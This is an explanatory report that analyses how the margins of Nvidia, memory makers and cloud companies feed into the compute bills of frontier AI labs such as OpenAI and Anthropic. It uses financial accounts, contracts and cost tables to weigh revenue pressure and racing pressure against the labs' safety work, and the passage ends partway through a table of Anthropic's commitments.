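# How AI chip suppliers' margins affect frontier laboratories' pressure to commercialize

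## How the price of AI chips reaches a laboratory's budget

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Their main input is computing power, or compute. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. That is about 55 cents for every dollar of sales. Part of the money covers the cost of making chips and running data centers, and the rest is the suppliers' profit. If suppliers made less profit, laboratories could pay less for the same compute, but it is unclear whether they would then take more care over a dangerous technology or move faster.

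### Who makes, owns and rents the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips, known as GPUs, make up most of the world's AI compute. AMD sells competing GPUs. Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium, and Huawei sells its Ascend chips mainly in China. A chip designer pays other firms to make the chip and to supply memory and other components, so the price of a finished chip includes the profits of several companies.

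The biggest buyers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because they run data centers on a very large scale. They account for roughly half of Nvidia's data center revenue and pay somewhat less per chip than the average customer. According to Epoch AI, they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google held the most, mainly because of its TPUs.

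Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic's to about 1.2 million, with wide error bars on both. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison.

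Supplier profits affect OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, which get their compute from their parent companies. When OpenAI rents an Nvidia chip, its payment includes profit for both the cloud company and Nvidia. Google DeepMind pays no profit to an outside cloud company when it uses a TPU in a Google data center. Google still has to pay its own suppliers, and it spent an estimated $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, based on disclosures from Broadcom, which supplies them.

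Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, but they also own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its models. Forlini (2026) reported this in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has begun to lease capacity in data centers that partners will set up and manage for it, partly to depend less on its competitors. This may let it avoid paying some of the cloud companies' profit, but the price still includes the chip makers' profit.

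Laboratories use compute to train models, run experiments and serve customers (inference). Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. In 2024 research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs for finished models. Inference grows with sales and brings in money as it runs, so a laboratory can try to pass a higher chip price on to customers. An experiment earns nothing until it leads to a product, so the laboratory has to cover its cost from profits elsewhere or from investors.

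### Terms from the accounts

Five terms recur in the evidence.

- Gross margin is the share of a sale left after the direct cost of what the company sold. A chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 has a gross margin of 75%. "Supplier margin" here means the gross margins of all the chip makers, component makers and cloud companies behind a laboratory's compute bill.
- The rental price is what a customer pays to use one accelerator for one hour. On one-year rentals, an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).
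- Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what its business brings in, over a stated period. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).
- Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's sales times twelve. Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), although its actual revenue for the first three months of the year was only about $4.8 billion, the figure given in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. It is not a standard accounting measure, and for a fast-growing company it runs far ahead of the sales already made.
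- A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease future compute, often payable whether or not the laboratory uses it. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported.

A laboratory's bill for rented accelerators is the number of accelerators times the hours they run times the price per hour. Epoch AI works backwards from spending to estimate how much compute Anthropic had. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. At an assumed $1.95 per hour for 8,760 hours a year, that pays for the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s. A price ten cents lower would have saved Anthropic roughly $183 million a year on the same fleet.

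### From supplier margins to safety in five steps

The argument that high supplier margins make AI less safe has five steps. Each must be judged on different evidence, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Supplier margins raise the price of compute | Accounts of chip and cloud companies; market rental prices |
| The price raises the laboratory's bill | Laboratories' accounts and contracts; their purchases when prices moved; economic models of demand |
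| The bill raises the laboratory's need for revenue | Prospectuses, customer contracts and financing records |
| The need for revenue speeds up releases | Laboratories' decisions about when to launch |
| Faster releases reduce safety work | Laboratories' decisions about testing; studies of other industries under financial strain; economic models of competition |

Cloud companies buy AI chips and rent them to laboratories. If Nvidia lowered its prices, a cloud company could charge its customers less or keep the difference. Pass-through is the share of a change in the chip's price that reaches the laboratory's bill. For example, if a chip becomes $10,000 cheaper and the laboratory pays $6,000 less over the chip's life, pass-through is 60%.

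The type of chip a laboratory rents may affect how much it spends on compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, or 42% as much. Yet OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data center capacity, measured in electrical power, at the end of that year. Epoch AI offers one possible explanation, which is that Anthropic runs many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, or the spending and capacity figures may count different things, so the comparison is weak evidence about margins.

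Long-term contracts delay the effect of price changes. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on such contracts, and a customer that has agreed a price for several years gains little when market prices fall. The price of short-term compute follows the market more closely, and in 2026 it was high. Rijo reported that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, which helped push the company into an operating loss. By late November the market had begun to ease, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware. Laboratories with long contracts would benefit from lower prices mainly in their next purchases.

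"We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote of its compute commitments, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It owes much of the money regardless of demand, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Money from investors can also cover these bills. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), and that much money can postpone the need for sales, at least for as long as investors remain patient.

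A laboratory that needs revenue can raise prices or sell more of its existing model instead of releasing a new one early. It can also offer customers lower rates in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, as Anthropic has been doing with businesses. The argument that a need for revenue leads to early releases therefore depends on new models bringing in money that these other methods cannot. That is plausible in a market where customers switch to whichever model is best, but it needs evidence.

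Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, checking whether they conceal their aims, and monitoring how they behave in use. The possible harms range from cyberattacks to what Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An earlier release date leaves less time for this work, though a laboratory could compensate by starting tests sooner or putting more people and compute on them. Compute for safety research comes out of the same budget as everything else, so a high chip price makes that research more expensive too, even if release dates don't change.

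### Two answers about cheaper compute

If competition among chip makers cut the rental price of an accelerator from $2.00 to $1.50 an hour, a laboratory that runs 100,000 of them all year would pay about $1.31 billion instead of $1.75 billion, provided it kept using the same number.

On one view, the laboratory would then need about $440 million less in revenue or investment. It would have the money to hold a model back until tests finished, and a weak quarter would harm it less.

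On the other view, the laboratory would order more accelerators. Buying about 133,000 would use up the whole saving, and buying more would make the bill higher than before. Companies that previously could not afford to train a frontier model might also enter the market. Every competitor could run more experiments and train its next model sooner, so the time between releases would shrink.

The disagreement is partly about whether a compute bill is a fixed cost or a choice, and OpenAI's plans suggest a good deal of choice. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Its projected cash burn fell over the same months, so the company plans to use part of its improved prospects to buy more compute. This is weak evidence about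 the effect of chip prices, since OpenAI may have raised its target for other reasons, but it counts against the idea that a laboratory needs a set amount of compute and would keep any saving.

Chip supply also limits how much compute laboratories can buy. Growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic add compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expects that to continue through 2026. Within a few years, though, the top laboratories may use so much of the world's supply that they can grow only as fast as factories make chips. At that point, a lower supplier margin would not by itself give every laboratory more chips, because they would bid against one another for the same supply, and the price might well rise again.

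### Pressure to earn and pressure to be first

The two answers also differ on which pressure causes harm. Commercial pressure, or revenue pressure, is the need to release products and raise revenue by a certain time to pay bills or satisfy investors. Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work to reach a new capability before a rival. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies racing pressure directly and notes that a seller of compute with enough market power can influence how much its customers spend on safety.

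A laboratory with heavy debts and no close competitor would need revenue but would face little competitive pressure. Anthropic in October 2026 looked closer to the opposite case. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which was small beside its long-term commitments but left it in no immediate danger of running short. Even so, according to the commentary, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved AI that improves itself, and that it would not slow down on its own. These are one reader's conclusions from a long legal document, and companies have reasons to stress competition in a prospectus. If they are right, a smaller compute bill would have done little to relieve this competitive pressure.

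A fall in the price of compute could ease a laboratory's revenue pressure while increasing its pressure to race. Its own bill would shrink, giving it more time, but its rivals' bills would shrink too, and they may use the savings to catch up. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a lower price for all competitors reduces safety if greater capability makes a system sufficiently harder to keep safe, and increases safety otherwise.

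Financial and competitive pressures also reinforce each other. A laboratory that fears falling behind signs larger compute contracts, then has to find the revenue to pay for them. Individual decisions are hard to interpret because either pressure can lead to an early release. Timing can help distinguish them. A launch brought forward just before a funding round or a large payment suggests financial pressure, while one brought forward within days of a rival's announcement suggests competitive pressure.

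## Chip margins in supplier accounts

For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, net income of $65.3 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, which is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sold. Data center sales made up 93% of revenue, so the company-wide margin is a fair guide to what Nvidia earns on AI equipment. A laboratory's computing bill also includes the margins of Nvidia's suppliers and of the cloud company that buys from Nvidia.

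### Nvidia's results since 2023

Nvidia's revenue was $18.1 billion in the quarter to October 2023, according to Morningstar, so sales have grown more than sixfold in three years. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January. The annual figures below come from its February results (Nvidia, 2026), and the figures for the April and July quarters come from its August results (Nvidia, 2026).

| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Gross margin | Net income ($bn) |
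|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (to January 2025) | 130.5 | 75.0% | 72.9 |
| Fiscal 2026 (to January 2026) | 215.9 | 71.1% | 120.1 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | 74.9% | 58.3 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | 75.0% | 59.7 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% | 65.3 |

About half of the dip in fiscal 2026 came from a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China before US export rules stopped the sales. Without the charge, the year's margin would have been about 73%. Nvidia (2025) reported a margin of 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 and 73.4% a year later. Except in the quarter with the charge, the margin has stayed between 72.4% and 75.0% since late 2024, while quarterly sales have more than tripled. Nvidia's profit has grown because it sells far more equipment at a steady markup.

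Gross margin overstates profit because it excludes operating expenses such as research. Of every $100 in Nvidia's sales in the October 2026 quarter, about $25 paid for the goods, $8 paid for research, sales and administration, and $67 was operating profit. On the same volume, Nvidia could have cut its prices by two-thirds before making an operating loss. Its gross margin would then have been about 24%, just enough to cover its operating expenses.

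Part of Nvidia's margin is a reward for taking large risks on future demand. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The higher figure is more than three years of spending on goods at the October rate. If demand collapsed, Nvidia would owe money for components it could not sell.

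Nvidia's net income is a worse guide to its chip profits because it includes gains on shares in other companies, some of them AI laboratories. Those gains came to $23.7 billion before tax in the six months to July 2026, about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax income.

### Memory makers, Broadcom and cloud companies

A seller's price equals its cost divided by one minus its gross margin. When one company's price is the next company's cost, the markups compound. Suppose a memory maker spends $4 making a module and sells it to Nvidia for $10, a 60% margin. If Nvidia earns a 75% margin on the module, it charges a cloud company $40. A cloud company with a 30% margin must then collect about $57 in rent from its customers over the module's life, roughly 14 times what the module cost to make.

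*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Nvidia priced the memory in its Blackwell systems at a gross margin of about 75%. In Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping in August 2026, some of the memory plugs into a socket, so Nvidia can price it separately. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte for this memory in early 2026 and might pay more than $13 by the end of the year. It argued that Nvidia could reasonably charge a 60% margin on it. At that margin, a $5 increase in what Nvidia pays for memory adds $12.50 to the price of the system, compared with $20 at a 75% margin.

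Memory makers have gained the most from the shortage. According to Nishball and colleagues, memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. A maker that started with a 30% gross margin, and whose costs did not change, would have reached 88% if it had sold everything at the new price. Large buyers such as Nvidia buy under long-term agreements, so margins probably rose less than this.

Nvidia has absorbed part of the rise in memory prices. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors to expect a gross margin of 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 because memory had become expensive. She expected 72–73% the following year, once price increases that Nvidia had already arranged took effect. If the margin falls from 75% to 71.5% at unchanged prices, the cost of goods has risen by 14%. Getting back to 72.5% then takes a price increase of nearly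 4%, or more if memory prices keep rising. Customers would pay more even though Nvidia's margin was still below 75%. A lower margin at one supplier doesn't benefit laboratories when another supplier takes the difference.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, has been more restrained in its pricing. SemiAnalysis expected demand for TSMC's leading production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026, yet TSMC had hardly raised prices. SemiAnalysis called this a strategic error.

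Broadcom's role in supplying Google's TPUs is roughly comparable to Nvidia's in supplying GPUs. Broadcom reports results for its chip business as a whole, so its accounts don't show its margin on TPUs. A lower margin than Nvidia's may be one reason TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, but the two margins cover different costs. Nvidia pays its chip designers out of its gross margin, while Google employs its own engineers to design much of the TPU.

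The cloud company's margin is the hardest to estimate, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google publish profits for cloud businesses that sell much besides accelerators. It also changes quickly. SemiAnalysis found that prices for one-year H100 rentals rose 40% between October 2025 and the following spring. An owner's costs on chips it has already bought hardly change, so a company that earned a 20% gross margin at the old price would have earned about 43% at the new one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August that renting out GPUs was "insanely profitable". He had an interest in persuading cloud companies to buy more, but the rental prices are consistent with his claim for that period. Because the margin changes so much, estimates need to be calculated with several values, such as 10%, 30% and 50%.

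### The cost of an accelerator-hour

Companies measure large data centers by the electrical power they can draw. On the August call, Huang put the cost of one gigawatt of AI data center at about $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier. Nvidia's equipment now accounts for about $40 billion of that with Vera Rubin, or about two-thirds, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell and $18 billion for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The $40 billion covers processors and networking equipment as well as accelerators.

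Nvidia's figures are a seller's round numbers, and SemiAnalysis's estimates support only some of them. SemiAnalysis estimated the capital cost of a Vera Rubin system at $38.1 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Nvidia's figure. For the latest Blackwell system, it estimated $37.4 billion per gigawatt, far above Nvidia's $25 billion. The two companies may have counted different equipment or different versions of Blackwell. The agreement on Vera Rubin matters more for laboratories' future bills because cloud companies are now installing that system.

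Nvidia also said on the call that it expects a site in Ohio, with an initial 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI, to hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation, or about 353,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, an hour on one Vera Rubin accelerator would cost the laboratory about $4.64 if the Nvidia equipment lasted five years and everything else fifteen, electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and customers rented every accelerator around the clock from a cloud company with a 30% gross margin.

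| Part of the price | Dollars per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, processors and memory | 2.31 | 50% |
| Networking | 0.28 | 6% |
| Building, power supply, cooling and other equipment | 0.43 | 9% |
| Electricity | 0.23 | 5% |
| Cloud company's gross margin | 1.39 | 30% |
| Total | 4.64 | 100% |

The networking figure is an inference. Nishball and colleagues compared two similar clusters and found that paying 94% more for networking raised the total capital cost by 10%. This implies that networking is about 11% of the cheaper cluster's capital cost, and the table applies that share to Nvidia's equipment.

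Nvidia's share of the owner's costs depends on how long the building and other equipment last. If they also needed replacing after five years, the share would fall from 80% to 63%. Interest barely changes these shares, because the owner has to finance both the chips and the building, but it takes up much of the cloud company's margin. At 8% a year on an average debt of $30 billion per gigawatt, interest would use 78 of the 139 cents. Staff and repairs would reduce the margin further, and idle hours would raise the cost of each hour rented out.

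About $1.94 of the $4.64 is Nvidia's gross margin, which is 75% of the price of its equipment. The cloud company's margin of $1.39 brings the total to $3.33, or 72% of what the laboratory pays. This combined share ranges from 53% to 80% if the cloud margin is between 10% and 50% and Nvidia's equipment makes up 63% to 80% of the owner's costs. Nvidia's costs include the margins of TSMC and the memory makers, which could add at most 14 percentage points in the middle case, because that is all that remains of the equipment's price after Nvidia's margin.

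Supplier margin therefore probably makes up more than half of a bill for rented Nvidia accelerators, though the profit that suppliers could give up and stay in business is much smaller. Laboratories that rent TPUs or Trainium chips pay a different mix of margins, and the accounts give little information about it.

Individual customers may also pay more or less than the averages. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia charges most buyers similar prices for GPUs, although Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers pay somewhat less than the average customer. Networking prices vary more. In a SemiAnalysis survey of GPU cloud companies, one Nvidia network switch could cost a small AI cloud company twice what a hyperscaler paid. A laboratory that rents from CoreWeave may therefore be covering higher equipment costs than one that rents from Microsoft, but the comparison of clusters suggests a difference of only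 about 10%. A large laboratory may get a better deal than either by threatening to use rival chips.

### What a lower margin would save

If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve. A system that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% margin and $50 at a 50% margin. A laboratory's cloud bill would fall by less, because it also covers buildings, electricity and the cloud company's margin. If Nvidia's equipment made up 40% of the bill and the cloud company passed on the whole reduction, the bill would fall by 20%.

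A share of 40% corresponds to a cloud company with a high margin. In the next table, Nvidia's equipment is assumed to make up 80% of the owner's costs, and its price is cut in half. The last two columns show the results if the cloud company passes on half or all of its saving.

| Cloud company's gross margin | Nvidia equipment as share of bill | Fall in bill, 50% pass-through | Fall in bill, 100% pass-through |
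|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 56% | 14% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

If the building and other equipment wore out as quickly as the chips, every percentage after the first column would be about a fifth lower. A laboratory that bought its own Nvidia systems would save the most, up to 40%, because it wouldn't pay a cloud company.

A 14% to 28% reduction in Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 would have saved the company $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion, or 8% to 15% of its revenue in that period. This is an upper estimate because Anthropic runs many TPUs and Trainium chips, whose prices would fall only if Google and Amazon responded to cheaper Nvidia equipment.

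Savings of this size are large for a laboratory near break-even but small compared with the savings from better hardware. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a latest-generation Blackwell system produced about 17 times as much model output per GPU as the H100 and cost about 70% more per GPU to own and run, so the cost of a given amount of output fell roughly tenfold. Halving Nvidia's prices would at most halve that cost. If laboratories' spending kept growing through a tenfold fall in the cost of output, a 20% or 30% discount on accelerators is unlikely to stop that growth.

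### Who keeps the saving

If Nvidia halved its prices, the cloud company's cost in the $4.64 example would fall from $3.25 an hour to $1.95. The price the laboratory then pays depends on whether the cloud company has to compete for its business.

If there are spare accelerators, a cloud company that keeps its old price risks losing customers to one that lowers it. Competition would push the rental price down by about the $1.30 that each owner saves, to roughly $3.34. If cloud companies accepted the same 30% margin on their lower costs, the price could fall further, to $2.79, and pass-through would be above 100%. They might accept that margin because cheaper equipment also means less debt and interest.

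In a shortage, the rental price depends on how much customers will pay for the available accelerators. Suppose that laboratories and other customers want 1.2 million accelerators at $4.64 an hour and cloud companies have only one million. A discount from Nvidia would not increase that supply. A cloud company would have no reason to lower its rental price, since that would only bring more customers for the same machines. The laboratory would go on paying $4.64, and the cloud company's gross margin would rise from 30% to 58%. Pass-through would be zero, except under contracts that tie the rental price to the owner's costs.

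In May 2026, SemiAnalysis described a similar market, in which Nvidia had barely changed its prices while rents for its older chips were climbing and laboratories were earning more from each hour of computing. It estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% in a few months. Customers that earn more from an hour of computing can pay more for it. SemiAnalysis concluded that Nvidia was leaving profit to cloud companies, laboratories and memory makers, and that demand would remain strong if it charged more.

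In August, Nvidia expected the shortage to hold back its sales until at least January 2028. Its customers' forecasts implied that sales could double in the next fiscal year, but it planned for growth of about 70% because of the shortage. A supplier has good reason to tell investors that it cannot meet demand. In late November, The Information described unsold Nvidia servers, a sign that the shortage may already be easing, at least in parts of the market. If it does ease, more of any price cut would reach laboratories.

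Nvidia can also collect part of the rent through a scheme that Kress described on the call. It guarantees a minimum income on part of a small cloud company's data center and takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. "We get paid twice," she told investors. Where the scheme applies, Nvidia's earnings from an accelerator depend on rental revenue as well as the equipment price, so it could cut that price and still gain from high rents.

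If Nvidia raised its prices while accelerators were scarce, cloud companies would have trouble charging laboratories more, because rents would already be as high as customers will pay. The increase would come mostly out of the cloud companies' margins, at least until they bought fewer chips. High supplier margins are therefore partly a result of expensive compute, and in a shortage the rental price would fall only if the supply of accelerators grew or demand for them fell. Nvidia's margin affects a laboratory's bill more when accelerators are plentiful, because the rental price then stays close to what the equipment cost.

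## The need for revenue in laboratories' accounts and contracts

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent more than twice as much as it earned. Anthropic had much higher sales and came close to breaking even. Both companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. How badly each needs new revenue depends on when the payments fall due and how much cash it has to meet them.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects OpenAI's results from press reports on documents for investors. Anthropic published its results on November 2 in an amendment to its prospectus, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes them.

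| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Operating result | −13.5 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.9 | +2.5 |

OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, which used no cash in the quarter.

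Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while the other method gives $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, so operating results are easier to compare than revenue or profit margins.

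### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that revenue rose from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's entire revenue. Cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for customers, was $7.5 billion, and sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion. The operating loss was $20.92 billion.

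About half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the research budget and 81% of the cost of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Together, these amounts come to about $16.7 billion, close to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year.

Reports of OpenAI's net loss for 2025 range from nearly $39 billion to $60.4 billion. Much of either figure comes from changes in the value of investors' stakes, which used no cash, so the operating loss is a better measure of the company's need for money.

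OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.09 in the third. Its total adjusted loss still grew, because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, as Dina reported in December. The earlier forecast was therefore about $25 billion. Cash burn differs from an operating loss because share-based pay is an expense that uses no cash, while prepayments and equipment purchases use cash before most of the expense appears in the accounts.

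OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, but it still expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. Its spending roughly equals revenue plus cash burn, or about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. OpenAI therefore plans to spend about $65 billion of the $70 billion in extra revenue. Much of its future need for cash comes from plans to grow, and it could scale back any part of those plans it has not yet contracted for.

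OpenAI's July presentation to a business partner projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, alongside the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. Stan notes that partners would finance much of the construction, so the cash burn understates total spending on OpenAI's behalf. The presentation predates the latest forecast for 2026, and the five-year total may have risen since.

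OpenAI has to find this money while still operating at a loss. In early December it was trying to complete a $20 billion funding round, enough for about five months of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute costs

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, covered the first half of the year, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, up 77.4% from the second. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

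| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.6 |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned only about 50 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company attributes the later improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. When a laboratory's compute bill is fixed, it earns more per dollar of compute as sales rise. In the third quarter, demand exceeded that capacity, and Anthropic made up the difference with expensive short-term compute, which accounted for half of its compute bill.

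Most of that short-term compute probably came from SpaceX. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the same quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

Press figures for Anthropic's compute costs disagree partly because they cover different periods. The $5.6 billion that Forlini reported and the claim that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for each dollar of compute both cover only the second quarter. The average for the first half was $1.82, and the third-quarter figure was lower.

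Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half, plus $2.4 billion on serving customers. These total $12.1 billion, but compute and infrastructure for all purposes cost only $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. A budget of that size is possible, since Anthropic's operating costs for the half were about $17 billion.

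If the $2.4 billion is right and consists mostly of compute, serving customers took about a quarter of the compute bill, and the other $6.5 billion or so paid for research, training and any use that Anthropic does not count as a cost of sales. Anthropic does not need that other compute to serve current customers, but it may have to pay for it even if it sits idle.

Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for its current losses. Mowshowitz put its first-half cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. Revaluing notes that convert into shares caused the $80.7 billion net loss for that period and most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised $91.6 billion from its share offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies, according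 to Anthropic (2026). Together, these amounts total about $264 billion before fees and spending since September.

### Minimum payments and exit rights

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts require it to spend a minimum amount "regardless of actual usage". The table combines the terms Zinner described with the higher Google figure from the amendment.

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
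|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | After such a breach by Microsoft; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

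Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum, with some adjustments and exceptions. Its minimum commitments to three cloud suppliers total $276.2 billion. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late data center also delays its payments.

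One schedule in the amended prospectus shows Anthropic paying $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028 under its longer-term contracts. The schedule excludes leases that have not begun and contracts signed later.

Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX's capacity once all of it is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it could leave one agreement in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. SpaceX has the same right, so it could take the capacity back if another customer offered more. Anthropic might then have to replace it at the market price.

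Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity from Anthropic Direct, the data centers that partners will run for it. Its rent there comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop the SpaceX capacity first, because that contract costs more per month than any other Anthropic has named and is the easiest to leave. They also warn that some of the replacement capacity depends on suppliers that don't yet have financing, sites or permits. If those projects are delayed, Anthropic will need the SpaceX capacity for longer and have less power to negotiate the price.

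OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its minimum payments and exit rights are mostly unknown. Its $856 billion is a spending plan, and OpenAI may be legally required to pay much less.

### What the totals for Anthropic count

In October and November 2026, reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $389.9 billion to $895.4 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

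| Total ($bn) | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 389.9 | Kahn | Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, plus the SpaceX maximum |
| 475 | Kahn | The same, plus up to 86 for the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda |
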